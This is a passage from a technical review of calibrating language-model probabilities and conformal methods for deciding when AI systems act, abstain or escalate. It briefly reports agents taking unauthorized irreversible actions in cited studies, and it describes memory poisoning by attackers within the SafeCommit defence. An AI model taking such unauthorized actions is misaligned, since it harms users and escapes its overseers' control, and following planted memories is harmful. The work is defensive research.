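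| | "urgent review" | "immediate escalation" | "routine follow-up" | "insufficient information" | Total for urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Prompt B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Grouping the two urgent phrases removes the effect of the rewording, but their total of 0.55 is still below the reference value of 0.60. If the model regularly underestimates this value, calibration can correct the error.

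Dixon calls the route from phrases to states a *semantic map*. With the calibration that follows it, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Declare the states.
2. Fix the wording, order and format of the prompt.
3. Calculate the probability of each complete phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its successive pieces.
4. Add up the phrase probabilities for each state, and put everything that fits no state into a residual category.
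5. Divide each state's total by the sum for all declared states, so that the shares add up to 1. Record the residual separately.
6. On calibration cases with known reference posteriors, fit a correction that turns these shares into the reference posterior.
7. Test the correction on cases that played no part in the earlier steps.

The correction uses only the shares from step 5. If it also used the patient's record, it could predict the reference posterior directly from it, and its success would not be evidence about the language model.

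The residual matters because step 5 can make a weak signal look strong. Suppose a model assigns 12% to urgent phrases, 8% to routine ones and 80% to variations on "I can't give medical advice". Step 5 then gives shares of 60% and 40%, even though the model assigned only 20% of its probability to the declared states.

Let m be the probability on the declared states, and let e be the total error from putting phrases in the wrong group or miscalculating their probabilities. Dixon proves that if e is smaller than m, the errors in the final shares add up to at most 2e/m. With e = 0.03, this limit is 0.075 when m is 80% and 0.30 when m is 20%.

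### A test with known posteriors

To test the procedure, Dixon constructed 520 scenarios in which financial markets could be favourable, weakening or severely stressed. A fixed probability model linked these states to five pieces of evidence, such as company earnings and market volatility, so Dixon could calculate each reference posterior exactly. In the prompt, Dixon supplied the evidence, the starting probabilities and a definition of each state, and asked for one letter (A, B or C). Because each state had a single letter, the study tested calibration but not the grouping of phrases with the same meaning.

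Two older, small OpenAI models answered every scenario five times. Dixon used 240 scenarios to fit the correction, 80 to choose its settings, 100 to set the size of an uncertainty region and 100 for the final test. The errors below are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no overlap.

| Result on the 100 test scenarios | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
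|---|---|---|
| Average error before calibration | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| Average error after calibration | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| Most probable state is right, before calibration | 65.2% | 72.0% |
| Most probable state is right, after calibration | 80.8% | 79.8% |
| 90% regions that contain the reference posterior | 94 | 90 |

In one test scenario, a system acting on the raw probabilities would have been almost certain of the wrong state. Earnings were strong, credit was cheap and the economy was expanding, but funding conditions were only normal and volatility was high. The reference posterior gave the favourable state 94%. GPT-4.1-mini gave it 3% and put 97% on the weakening state, whose definition mentioned normal funding and high volatility. Calibration raised GPT-4.1-mini's estimate for the favourable state to 81% and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.3% to 77%.

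Calibration can't recover information that the word probabilities have lost. Some scenarios with clearly different reference posteriors produced nearly the same word probabilities. Dixon averaged five repeats of each question, but over 98% of the squared error remained. Adding calibration scenarios beyond about 120 also brought little improvement. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average error fell from 0.045 with 30 scenarios to 0.039 with all 240. The remaining errors are probably due mostly to the word probabilities themselves and to the simple form of the correction.

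The study also gives a reason to be careful about using entropy to trigger escalation. The correlation between the entropy of the word probabilities and the entropy of the reference posterior was about zero before calibration and 0.74 after. A system that escalated whenever its raw word probabilities were spread out would have done poorly at identifying the uncertain scenarios.

### How wide the regions are

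The 90% regions contain probability distributions rather than states, so they are closer to credal sets than to plausible sets. Their coverage was close to the target, although 90 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 82% and 95%.

The regions are also very wide. For GPT-4.1-mini, each one includes every distribution whose divergence from the estimate is at most 0.137. If the estimate gives a state 60%, its probability could be anywhere from about 12% to 99%. For GPT-4o-mini, the radius is 0.092 and the range is about 19% to 94%. If an assistant using GPT-4.1-mini answered only when the lower bound on its answer's probability was at least 50%, it would need an estimate of about 94% to answer.

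These regions are therefore a poor basis for a plausible set. Even if GPT-4.1-mini's estimate for an emergency were zero, the region would include probabilities up to about 34%, so a clinic that required a probability below 5% to rule out an emergency could never rule one out. This is partly because every scenario gets the same radius, which has to be large enough for the difficult ones. A method with smaller regions for easy cases might do much better.

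### Word probabilities and printed confidence

A simpler approach is to ask the model to write down how confident it is. Dixon compared the two approaches on short market commentaries, using four states: willingness to take risks, avoidance of risk, a mixed picture and "unsure". Reviewers had checked the reference answers by hand against written definitions. The test had 200 records in 60 groups of related records.

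Using word probabilities identified the right state in 88.5% of records, compared with 81.5% using printed probabilities. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 13 percentage points, so the advantage is probably real but could be small. Word probabilities also did better on two scores that penalize confident mistakes. The reference answers described what the commentary supported, not what markets did next, so these results don't measure forecasting.

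This comparison still matters to a clinic choosing which score to calibrate. Printed confidence is easier to obtain, because some services don't reveal word probabilities, but it may discard useful information. The clinic could calibrate both scores on its own messages and keep whichever leads to fewer handovers at the same risk level.

### Changing the wording and the order

A correction fitted to one prompt may fail on another. Dixon rewrote the prompts for 24 scenarios without changing the information in them and ran each version twice. The estimate stayed within a margin chosen in advance in 93.8% of runs for GPT-4.1-mini and in all runs for GPT-4o-mini. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions of the states lowered the rates to 70.8% and 81.3%, respectively.

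The clinic should therefore treat the order of its prompt as part of the measuring instrument. Even a seemingly minor change, such as moving the patient's message from the end of the prompt to the beginning, could invalidate the calibration. If the clinic needs several formats, it can calibrate each one. In a simulation by Dixon, a shift caused by the prompt raised the average error from 0.165 to 0.235, and a correction set before the test reduced it to 0.174.

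A model that always gave the same probabilities would pass every rewording test, so Dixon also changed the evidence. Removing it made the estimates much worse, raising the average error by 0.17 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini. In a smaller test with 12 scenarios per model, replacing one fact with a contradictory one moved the estimate in the right direction in 95.8% and 100% of runs. Adding an irrelevant administrative sentence moved it only slightly on average. With so few scenarios, these tests could easily have missed a wording that causes problems.

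### When some probabilities are missing

Some services return only the most probable words. If the word for an emergency isn't among them, its probability is unknown, and treating it as zero could remove the emergency from consideration.

Dixon instead keeps every distribution that fits the returned numbers. Suppose a service returns 0.55 and 0.25 for two of four states. The other two share the remaining 0.20, so the possible distributions are

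(0.55, 0.25, a, 0.20 − a), with a between 0 and 0.20.

Nothing in the returned probabilities justifies splitting the remainder equally to get a single distribution. The set's width, the sum of the absolute differences between its two most distant members, is twice the missing probability, or 0.40 here. If only one state's probability is missing, however, the set contains a single distribution, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

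The correction that converts word probabilities into a posterior then has to be applied to every member of the set, which gives a set of *compatible posteriors*. If the correction can magnify differences up to 1.5 times, the width could grow from 0.40 to 0.60.

A wide set can still support an action. Suppose that, after calibration, the dizzy patient has a 55% chance of a drug side effect (s2) and a 25% chance of something harmless (s3). The other 20% is split in unknown proportions between an emergency (s1) and the illness that the clinic can do little about (s4). With the clinic's original utilities, the appointment averages between 7.1 and 7.5 points and the nurse between 5.4 and 6.0, so the appointment is the best action however that 20% is split.

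Dixon checked the construction in simulations where a program returned only the two largest of four probabilities. The set contained the true distribution in all 400 runs at each setting. Its average width grew from 0.14 to 0.70 as the omitted probabilities became larger, because the construction does not guess how to divide their total.

Another set of simulations combined missing probability with an imprecisely fitted relationship between states and words and random error in the new measurement. Across 81 combinations, regions designed to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it at least 99% of the time. But they could be too wide to be useful. In one setting, the average region covered about half of the possible range even when no probability was missing. When the missing information meant that the measured probability could lie anywhere in an interval 0.15 wide, the region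 covered three quarters of the range.

The method also requires the service to report the total missing probability. That is realistic when the model chooses from a short list of answers. In the market study, the three letters accounted for at least 99.9999% of the probability. With free text, a list of the most probable words may not show the total probability of the phrases it leaves out, so the clinic couldn't bound the set in the same way.

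### Accept, reject or unresolved

A correction can be accurate on average and still magnify small errors in some cases. If a model's probability for urgent phrases hardly changes with the patient's condition, the correction has to turn tiny differences in that probability into large differences in the posterior. In one of Dixon's examples, changing a word probability from 0.60 to 0.61 shifts the recovered log-odds by 0.04 when the model responds strongly to the evidence, but by 0.84 when it responds weakly.

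The stability test estimates κ, here the largest factor by which the correction magnifies a small change anywhere in the range where the clinic will use it. (This is a different quantity from the error cost κ in the decision threshold.) The test then compares a confidence interval for κ with a limit, which is 1 in Dixon's version:

- If the whole interval is below the limit, the test accepts the correction as stable. An estimate of 0.80 with a margin of 0.05 passes.
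- If the whole interval is above the limit, the test rejects it. An estimate of 1.20 with the same margin fails.
- If the interval includes the limit, the result is unresolved. This happens with an estimate of 0.98 and a margin of 0.05.

Dixon tried the test on simulated data with true values of 0.75, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.25. It never accepted an unstable correction or rejected a stable one, but it often left the cases at 0.95 and 1.05 unresolved. With only 80 runs for each setting, an error rate of a few percent could have gone unnoticed.

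Some unresolved results are unavoidable. Dixon gave an ideal test the exact form of the two possibilities it had to distinguish. When the two were closer than a theoretical limit, the test was right only 61.5% of the time with 2,000 observations. A system that always had to choose between "stable" and "unstable" would be guessing in such cases.

Dixon did not run this test on the language-model data. A related diagnostic on those data gave a warning, because the fitted corrections magnified some changes in the word probabilities about 20 times as much as others.

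Dixon links the results of these checks to what a system should do next. For the clinic, the responses could be:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The word probabilities are nearly complete, the correction is stable and the case resembles the calibration cases | Use the estimate |
| Some probability is missing, but the service reports the total | Use the set of compatible posteriors, and act only if one action is good enough across it |
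| The stability test is unresolved | Send the case for review, and collect more calibration cases |
| The stability test rejects the correction | Abstain or escalate, and look for a more informative prompt |
| Much of the probability falls outside the declared states | Abstain or escalate, and add the missing phrases or states |
| The model, the prompt or the type of case has changed | Recalibrate before using the estimates again |

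As with other thresholds, the clinic has to choose the cut-offs in advance, such as how much probability may fall outside the declared states.

### Models that are calibrated without a correction

Some language models give a reliable probability for their top answer without correction. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied *base models*, which are trained only to predict the next piece of text, with no further training as assistants.

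For each question, they drew 50 answers and grouped them by meaning. The model's confidence was the share of answers in the largest group, and it counted as right if that group matched the known answer. Calibration here means only that this confidence matches how often the model is right.

They ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. The prompts included five worked examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. The small models were about as well calibrated as the large ones because they were wrong more often but correspondingly less confident.

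Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by how base models learn. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could predict its training text better by lowering the probability of its most likely answer on those questions. Training should produce such an improvement if it is easy to learn. But the model has to adjust the probability of its first word, so before it starts writing, it needs some internal estimate of which answer it will give.

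The researchers proved parts of this argument and tested its main prediction. They trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Across five model sizes and three answer styles, the models were generally better calibrated where the add-ons could easily learn to predict that distribution.

### When calibration breaks down

Step-by-step reasoning breaks this mechanism because a model often can't predict its answer before working through the problem. The base version of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, had a calibration error on competition mathematics of about 0.03 for short answers and 0.02 for full sentences, but 0.20 with reasoning.

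The base models were underconfident when they reasoned. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts ended in other answers. In a clinic, this would lead to needless handovers, a much safer error than overconfidence.

Training a model to be an assistant often makes it overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on people's preferences between answers was much worse. Imitation training still rewards a model for predicting text with the right probabilities, while preference training rewards it for producing the preferred answer. In the abstract of the conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues report that instruction tuning in general breaks calibration, but their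 Mistral comparison suggests that the type of training matters.

Deployed assistants have usually had training beyond next-word prediction, and many reason before answering. The clinic therefore shouldn't assume that its assistant's raw probabilities are calibrated. Dixon's results support this caution, since both models in the market study were chat models with large errors before calibration.

The calibration result covers only the most probable meaning, but the clinic's plausible set also depends on the smaller probabilities. If a base model gives "harmless" 80% and is right 80% of the time, its probabilities for the other states could still be badly wrong. It might give an emergency 1% when the true figure is 15%. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect the full distribution to be calibrated, because training would have to learn far too many possible corrections.

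### When nobody knows the right probability

Dixon could measure errors in the posterior because the market scenarios came from a known probability model. A clinic can find out whether a patient had a stroke, but not whether the chance of a stroke was 60% given the message. An expert or a statistical model could supply a reference value, but if that value were wrong, a correction trained on it would reproduce the error.

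If a reliable reference model worked on every message, the clinic could use it directly and wouldn't need the language model. Dixon's method makes more sense if the reference model is too expensive for everyday use, or if it needs test results that aren't available when the message arrives. The market study doesn't test this situation, because its evidence was already in a form the reference model could use.

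The clinic doesn't need a reference posterior if it only wants a plausible set with known coverage, because split conformal prediction uses the true state of each calibration case, not the correct probabilities. The clinic could label a few hundred old messages with what turned out to be wrong with each patient, use the shares from the semantic map as scores, and choose a threshold.

For rules that use probabilities, such as maximizing expected utility, the clinic could compare its estimates with outcomes to check whether they are calibrated. Calibration is weaker evidence than Dixon's because errors can cancel out. For example, a 60% estimate of needing urgent care would be calibrated even if half the patients given that estimate had a 30% chance and the other half had a 90% chance.

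Either way, someone has to decide what the states are. Dixon points out that repeated measurements can't reveal a mistake in how the phrases are grouped, because each repeat contains the same mistake. If the clinic had put "see a doctor this week" in the urgent group, the estimates could be consistent and still wrong. In a simulation by Dixon, a 5% error in the grouping raised the average error from 0.165 to 0.186 and biased the estimates. A second person could group the phrases independently, and the clinic could then check whether the differences between the two groupings would change any decisions.

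Nakkiran and colleagues drew the states from the model's own answers, which avoids writing a list but can leave out rare states. If a model gives an emergency a 1% chance, there is about a 61% chance that none of 50 sampled answers will mention it. With a declared list, the clinic can look up the probability of "call an ambulance" directly, even if the model would rarely write it.

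## Simulations in which the true state is known

If the clinic's assistant sends a patient home and the patient later goes to a different hospital, the clinic may never learn that the advice was wrong. In a simulation, the program that generates each case also records its true state, so researchers can count every unsafe action and compare the total with the promised limit. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) notes that coverage has a built-in benchmark, the level the method is supposed to reach.

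Simulation also lets researchers change one condition at a time, such as how often the true state is missing from the list of candidates. But they have to invent the rest of the data, and Sauer, Lange and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data* that readers may apply the results to real cases that the invented ones don't resemble.

### How SafeCommit decides

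SafeCommit, the system behind several of the bounds above, sits between an agent that proposes actions and the tools that carry them out. Akewar and Ranjan designed it for agents whose stored memories may be out of date, contradictory, planted by an attacker or based on a permission that has lapsed. It works in seven steps:

1. List the candidate states, using memories, current observations, tool results and policies. A language model may suggest states, but its explanation of why an action is safe doesn't count as proof.
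2. Remove any state that contradicts hard evidence, such as one that requires an impossible timestamp.
3. Score the rest. A state scores worse if it relies on old or doubtful sources, or conflicts with other evidence, tool results or policy. Drop the states that score worse than the conformal threshold.
4. Merge states that permit the same actions.
5. For each proposed action, find the *blocking states*, which are the plausible states where it would be unsafe. If an action has none, certify it and carry it out.
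6. If every action has a blocking state, run the most useful probe and start again with the result.
7. If no probe is worth its cost or the budget has run out, fall back. The system defers if new evidence may arrive later, escalates if someone else has to approve the action, and abstains if no acceptable action seems possible.

Step 5 needs a *safety map*, which specifies the safe actions in each state. For an email, the map might cover who may receive it and how sensitive the attachment is.

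### Deleting a folder and sending an email

In Akewar and Ranjan's example, an agent has to delete temporary files and email a completion note. According to its memory, a certain folder is disposable and a certain address is the approved recipient. A directory listing shows recent files, but not whether the folder's path now leads somewhere else. The recipient's record has no recent information about its source.

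Three states remain plausible. In the first, both memories are correct and both actions are safe. In the second, the folder now holds shared results, so deleting it is unsafe but sending the email is safe. In the third, the recipient's record is outdated or an attacker planted it, so sending the email is unsafe. Neither action is safe in all three states, so the agent has to probe.

SafeCommit scores a probe by

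(expected drop in blocking weight) / (cost of the probe + a small constant),

where an action's blocking weight is the total weight of its blocking states. The calculation uses whichever action the probe helps most. Suppose the three states have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, deletion is unsafe only in the second state, and each check costs 1. An ownership check on the folder has a 70% chance of ruling out the second state, so it removes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 of blocking weight on average. Looking up the recipient removes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. SafeCommit would therefore check the folder first, unless that check cost more than about 2.3 times as much as the lookup.

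*Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) instead picks the question that should leave the smallest set of possible answers. This makes sense in Twenty Questions, one of its test cases, because the aim is to identify the answer, but an agent choosing an action needs to remove blocking states.

After its probes, the agent might send the email, move the folder somewhere recoverable instead of deleting it, or escalate if the recipient is still in doubt. But none of the three states combines a shared folder with a wrong recipient. If the ownership check found a shared folder, only the second state would fit, and SafeCommit would send the email without checking the address. Adding a fourth state would fix this, but it is easy to list two problems separately and forget that they can occur together.

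### Unsafe actions in the simulation

Akewar and Ranjan tested SafeCommit on simulated episodes with three to six candidate states, one of them true, and three possible actions. A program scored each state and sometimes gave false states deceptively good scores. SafeCommit could use up to two probes per episode, each of which correctly revealed whether a particular state was the true one. For each of 10 random seeds, the researchers used 2,000 episodes to set the threshold for α = 5% and another 4,000 to test it.

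| Policy | Overall error rate | Answer rate | Unsafe share of actions taken | Average probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-scoring state | 41.2% | 100% | 41.2% | 0 |
| Hold back if the scores are close | 19.2% | 67.3% | 28.5% | 0 |
| Probe one random state, then act | 4.8% | 100% | 4.8% | 0.64 |
| Certification without probes | 2.5% | 47.2% | 5.3% | 0 |
| Certification with targeted probes | 2.6% | 100% | 2.6% | 0.55 |

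Without probes, certification kept the overall error rate at 2.5%, well below the 5% limit, but the system acted in only 47.2% of episodes. About 5.3% of its actions were therefore unsafe (2.5% / 47.2%). This doesn't break the guarantee, which limits errors as a share of all episodes.

With probes, the system acted in every episode, and the overall error rate rose by only 0.1 percentage points. The rise was small mainly because the simulated probes are never wrong. If the true state survives the filter in step 3, no probe can remove it, so any certified action is safe. The errors come from episodes where the filter dropped the true state. Even then, the action is sometimes safe, because an action allowed in a false state can also be allowed in the true one. This helps explain why the error rate is about half the limit.

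A much simpler policy, checking one random state, cut the error rate from 41.2% to 4.8%, which is 94% of the reduction that full SafeCommit achieved. When Akewar and Ranjan limited SafeCommit to one probe, it completed 95.1% of tasks, almost the same as the random probe's 95.2%. But SafeCommit's error rate was lower, at 2.6%, because it fell back in 2.4% of episodes instead of acting on a guess. Certification therefore improved on a random check mainly by identifying cases where one check was not enough.

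Most of this benefit came from episodes with contradictory records, where SafeCommit reduced the error rate from 8.2% with a random probe to 1.2%. In episodes with memories planted by an attacker, the rate fell only from 4.8% to 3.9%.

A stricter limit of α = 1% also lowered the error rate, to 0.6%, and raised task success from 97.4% to 99.4%, with 0.13 more probes per episode. There would be little reason to accept α = 5% if real probes were this easy and reliable, but a clinic's questions take up patients' time, and patients sometimes give wrong answers.

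### When the true state is missing

The main test always included the true state among the candidates. In a further test, Akewar and Ranjan randomly left it out in some episodes and kept α at 5%.

| True state missing | Overall error rate | Bound α + β | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.0% | 0% |
| 5.0% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10.1% | 10.1% | 15.1% | 0% |

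The bound held each time, but the fallback rate stayed at zero, so an incomplete list never led SafeCommit to hand over a case. These figures imply that about three quarters of the episodes in which the list omitted the true state ended in an unsafe action.

In such an episode, every probe correctly shows that the state it tests is false. SafeCommit removes that state and continues until the remaining states, which are also false, all support the same action. One possible fix is to require a probe that confirms a state before any irreversible action. That would catch missing states in this simulator, but it would require more probes. It would be harder to do in a clinic because few single questions can confirm a diagnosis.

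### Finding the smallest set of likely scenes

SafeCommit's simulator has at most six states per episode, but a robot that is unsure about 20 yes-or-no facts faces over a million possible states. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) deals with this by finding the *minimal belief set*, the smallest set of states whose total probability reaches a chosen level θ.

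A model that can read images answers questions about the robot's camera view, such as "Is the top shelf clear?" The method takes the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and applies a correction fitted to labelled scenes to get a probability for each fact. It multiplies these, as if the model's errors were independent, to get a probability for each state. It then rules out impossible states, such as one item being in two places, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

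Their search algorithm, PRaVaSS, avoids listing every state:

1. Put the state with the most probable answer to every question on a waiting list.
2. Take the most probable state off the list. If it is possible, add it to the set.
3. Put every new state that differs from it by one fact on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set's total probability reaches θ.

Azran and Keren give a numerical example with three facts, which could be, for instance, that the eggs are on the counter, that the eggs are in the fridge, and that the fridge is open. Their probabilities are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, in that order. Exactly one of the first two facts must be true, and θ is 0.8.

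| Eggs | Fridge | Product of probabilities | After removing impossible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the fridge | Open | 0.378 | 0.70 |
| In both places | Open | 0.252 | Impossible |
| In neither place | Open | 0.162 | Impossible |
| On the counter | Open | 0.108 | 0.20 |

The search takes the states in this order. It stops after the fourth because the two possible states have a total probability of 0.90. It has to explore the neighbours of impossible states because moving the eggs from the fridge to the counter changes two facts at once. Changing a fact from its more probable value never raises a state's probability, so no undiscovered state can be more probable than the one the search takes next.

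With θ set to 99% and a limit of 10 seconds, PRaVaSS solved 96.7% of the test cases. A program that listed every state solved 76.5%, and it solved no case with more than 24 facts.

### Planning for several states

Azran and Keren tested whether these sets help a robot plan in two simulated settings, one with blocks and one with groceries. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, read the images. Their program looked for the largest set of the most probable states for which a planner could find one plan that worked in all of them. They compared this method with planning from the single most probable state, and with leaving the most doubtful facts open and fixing the rest.

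| What the planner used | Success with blocks | Success with groceries |
|---|---|---|
| The best guess | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Doubtful facts left open | 16.8% | 73.3% |
| A belief set with weaker rules about impossible states | 16.2% | 73.2% |
| A belief set with the full rules | 32.6% | 80.0% |

The belief set was useful only with the full rules. With the weaker rules, it did no better than the best guess on blocks. The full rules weren't enough by themselves, because the method that left doubtful facts open also used them and gained very little.

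Even the best method failed on two thirds of the block tasks, while planning from the true state solved them all in a later run. One reason is that the program shrinks the set until a plan exists, so the final set may leave out the true state. But across groups of block tasks, the probability in that final set had a correlation of 0.87 with the success rate. A robot could therefore escalate whenever this probability fell below a minimum.

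In another test, a household robot planned 115 tasks with some facts hidden, such as which closed cupboard held an object. It succeeded in 72.2% of tasks when it planned from its best guess and in 93.0% when it planned from the belief set. After it learned one randomly chosen relevant fact, these rates rose to 80.0% and 96.5%. Planning for several possibilities without the extra fact was therefore more successful than planning from the best guess with it.

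### Claimed probability and actual coverage

The level θ is a probability that the method calculates. Azran and Keren used the recorded true states to compare θ with the measured coverage. The average set size is in brackets.

| θ | Blocks | Groceries | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% (1.3) | 41% (2.0) | 68% (25) |
| 90% | 93% (4.4) | 78% (27) | 86% (1,039) |
| 95% | 96% (7.4) | 85% (64) | 89% (2,738) |
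| 99% | 98% (19) | 96% (248) | 94% (14,548) |

For groceries, a "90%" set contained the true state only 78% of the time. Reaching 90% coverage would require a θ between 95% and 99%. The sets would then contain about 64 to 248 states instead of 27, and a plan that works in all of them would be harder to find.

Coverage also depended heavily on the model that read the images. At θ = 90%, it ranged from 44% to 95% across six models and the three settings. Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, had the lowest coverage, on the blocks.

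Part of the problem could be that errors occur together, as when poor lighting affects several facts at once. Azran and Keren tested this by simulating shared errors while keeping the probability of each fact correct. The probabilities assigned to the sets were then at most 4.4 percentage points too high, although the sets were up to 4.6 times as large as necessary. The gap for groceries was much larger than 4.4 points, so inaccurate probabilities for individual facts were probably part of the cause. Real errors might also be related in ways this test didn't include.

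The developer could correct θ with split conformal prediction. For each labelled scene, the developer would run the search until it reached the true state and record the total probability up to that point. Applying the usual rank formula to these totals would give a value of θ with known average coverage. Azran and Keren leave this kind of calibration to future work.

### What invented states leave untested

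In SafeCommit's simulation, the same program generated the calibration and test episodes, so the main statistical assumption held by design. The low error rates are therefore good evidence that the method works as the proof implies, but little evidence of how often a real system would list the true state or score it well. Akewar and Ranjan describe the simulation as a check of the mechanism.

Real models can judge evidence badly in ways that invented scores don't capture. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested small language models by giving them a current record with the right answer and an outdated note that contradicted it. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, always ignored a plain outdated note but always followed one made to look as current as possible. SafeCommit's suggested score also uses the age of evidence, so a misdated record could lead it to discard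 the true state. The threshold would account for this only if misdated records were about as common in the calibration cases as in real cases.

Models can also misread the current situation. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models could compare stored descriptions of an icy grid with its current layout after some safe cells had turned into deadly holes. When working from text, the more capable models found most of the outdated entries. When working from images, the open model GLM-5.1 flagged only 4.5% of the entries in which a hole was wrongly listed as safe, and 5.0% of those in which a cell was correctly listed as safe. A plausible set built from its judgements would usually miss the new holes.

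The same study supports SafeCommit's decision to check the action itself. When the changes occurred in clusters, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, died in 28.0% of text-based runs without memory and 74.4% of those with outdated memory. Removing the entries it had flagged as outdated cut the death rate to 31.6%. Even after the wrong entries were gone, it sometimes walked into holes visible in the current layout. A line of code that checked the next cell would have blocked those steps. Few real tasks have such a simple safety rule, and coverage doesn't protect against a wrong safety map.

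Replacing this code with a language model would be risky. In the tasks by Li and colleagues, which also depend on whether one action suits every case that is still possible, GPT-6 Astra got all six decisions right in only 65% of groups. On a subset of these tasks, with prompts that already specified what the response had to contain, 94.6% of its decisions were correct. Also asking for evidence, such as the action the model would choose in each case, raised this to 97.6%.

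SafeCommit's simulation also treats every safe action as a success. Real agents can take actions that are safe but useless, such as writing a log entry. Because SafeCommit acts as soon as any action passes, it might write the entry and never check the folder. A designer could prevent this by requiring a minimum benefit for an action to pass.

The simulation also leaves out what an agent does after its first action. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) copied a simulated software environment at 1,036 decision points and tried each permitted type of action, then let the agent continue alone. An unauthorized irreversible action occurred in 4.3% of runs that began with a question to the user and 3.7% of those that began with an irreversible action. A harmless first step therefore doesn't make the rest of the run safe, so SafeCommit would have to check every later action too.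 The difference between the two rates doesn't show that asking is more dangerous, because irreversible actions were available at far fewer decision points.

A more realistic simulation could take its outdated records and lapsed permissions from the logs of working agents. Sauer and colleagues found that simulations based on real data usually draw on only one or two datasets, often chosen without explanation. They recommend choosing datasets by criteria stated in advance. Doing so here would make it clearer which agents the results apply to.

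## Benchmark tests on question answering

Benchmarks of questions with known answers test the mistakes that real models make, whereas in a simulation the researchers choose how a model goes wrong. The benchmark questions are usually simpler than a clinic's messages. Researchers have used these benchmarks to compare two ways of deciding when a model should answer. The first gives each answer a score and uses labelled questions to set the threshold for answering. The second keeps several versions of a model and answers only when their probabilities agree closely enough.

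### Counting answers that agree

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, tested an early version of the first approach:

1. Ask the model a question and keep the answer it gives when it always picks the most probable word.
2. Draw ten more answers at random.
3. Ask the model how many of the ten mean the same as the first. The score is the expected number, calculated from the probabilities that the model gives to "1", "2" and so on.
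4. Answer if the score reaches the threshold, and abstain otherwise.

The threshold was set by conformal risk control, which limits the overall error rate. The model was Gemini Pro, released by Google in 2023. In one set of questions, Temporal Sequences, the model was told where witnesses saw someone during a day and had to work out when that person could have been somewhere else. The other set, TriviaQA, tests general knowledge, and the model had to answer without consulting any sources.

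| Questions | Limit on overall error | Observed overall error | Answer rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | 8.2% | 88% | 9% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | 3.5% | 67% | 5% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 14.2% | 89% | 16% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 7.1% | 35% | 20% |

These are averages for the largest calibration sets, which had 3,200 and 800 questions. The last column follows from the two before it. On average, the errors stayed within every limit. But on TriviaQA, the stricter limit cut the answer rate from 89% to 35%, and the remaining answers were wrong slightly more often. The highest scores therefore did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

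A simpler score, which counts how many of the other answers match the first, did even worse. With a 10% limit and at least 300 calibration questions from TriviaQA, the system refused every question. This is probably because all ten samples agreed on a wrong answer for more than 10% of the questions, and no threshold can be stricter than full agreement. Calibration still counted those confident errors and stopped the system from answering.

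The best score also depended on the length of the answers. On Temporal Sequences, where answers could be long, the system could answer 67% of questions at the 5% limit when it used the expected number of matches, but only 39% when it used the probability of the answer's exact wording. On TriviaQA, where answers were short, it could answer 46% at the 10% limit using the probability of the exact wording, compared with 35% using the expected number of matches.

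### Limiting errors among the answers given

A limit on the overall error rate allowed one in five TriviaQA answers to be wrong. Wang and colleagues instead limit selective risk with their method *COIN*, which uses an exact binomial bound. COIN's score is the entropy of the options for multiple-choice questions and semantic entropy for open ones. They tested five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and randomly split the questions into calibration and test sets 100 times.

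The table shows the average selective risk for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, with half or a tenth of the questions used for calibration. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Limit on selective risk | CommonsenseQA, half | CommonsenseQA, a tenth | TriviaQA, half | TriviaQA, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 12.6% | 10.2% |
| 19% | 16.5% | 16.2% | 16.9% | 15.2% |
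| 23% | 16.5% | 16.4% | 19.1% | 17.0% |

With less calibration data, the bound is looser and the system has to abstain more often. On CommonsenseQA, the error rate levels off at 16.5%, when the system is answering every question, so meeting the 15% limit required only a small improvement. A clinic would probably want a limit nearer 1%.

Wang and colleagues measured the share of right answers that the system kept, and counted it as zero whenever the test error exceeded the limit. With a 15% error limit on CommonsenseQA, this share was 85%. This share and the error rates together imply that the system answered at least about 83% of the questions.

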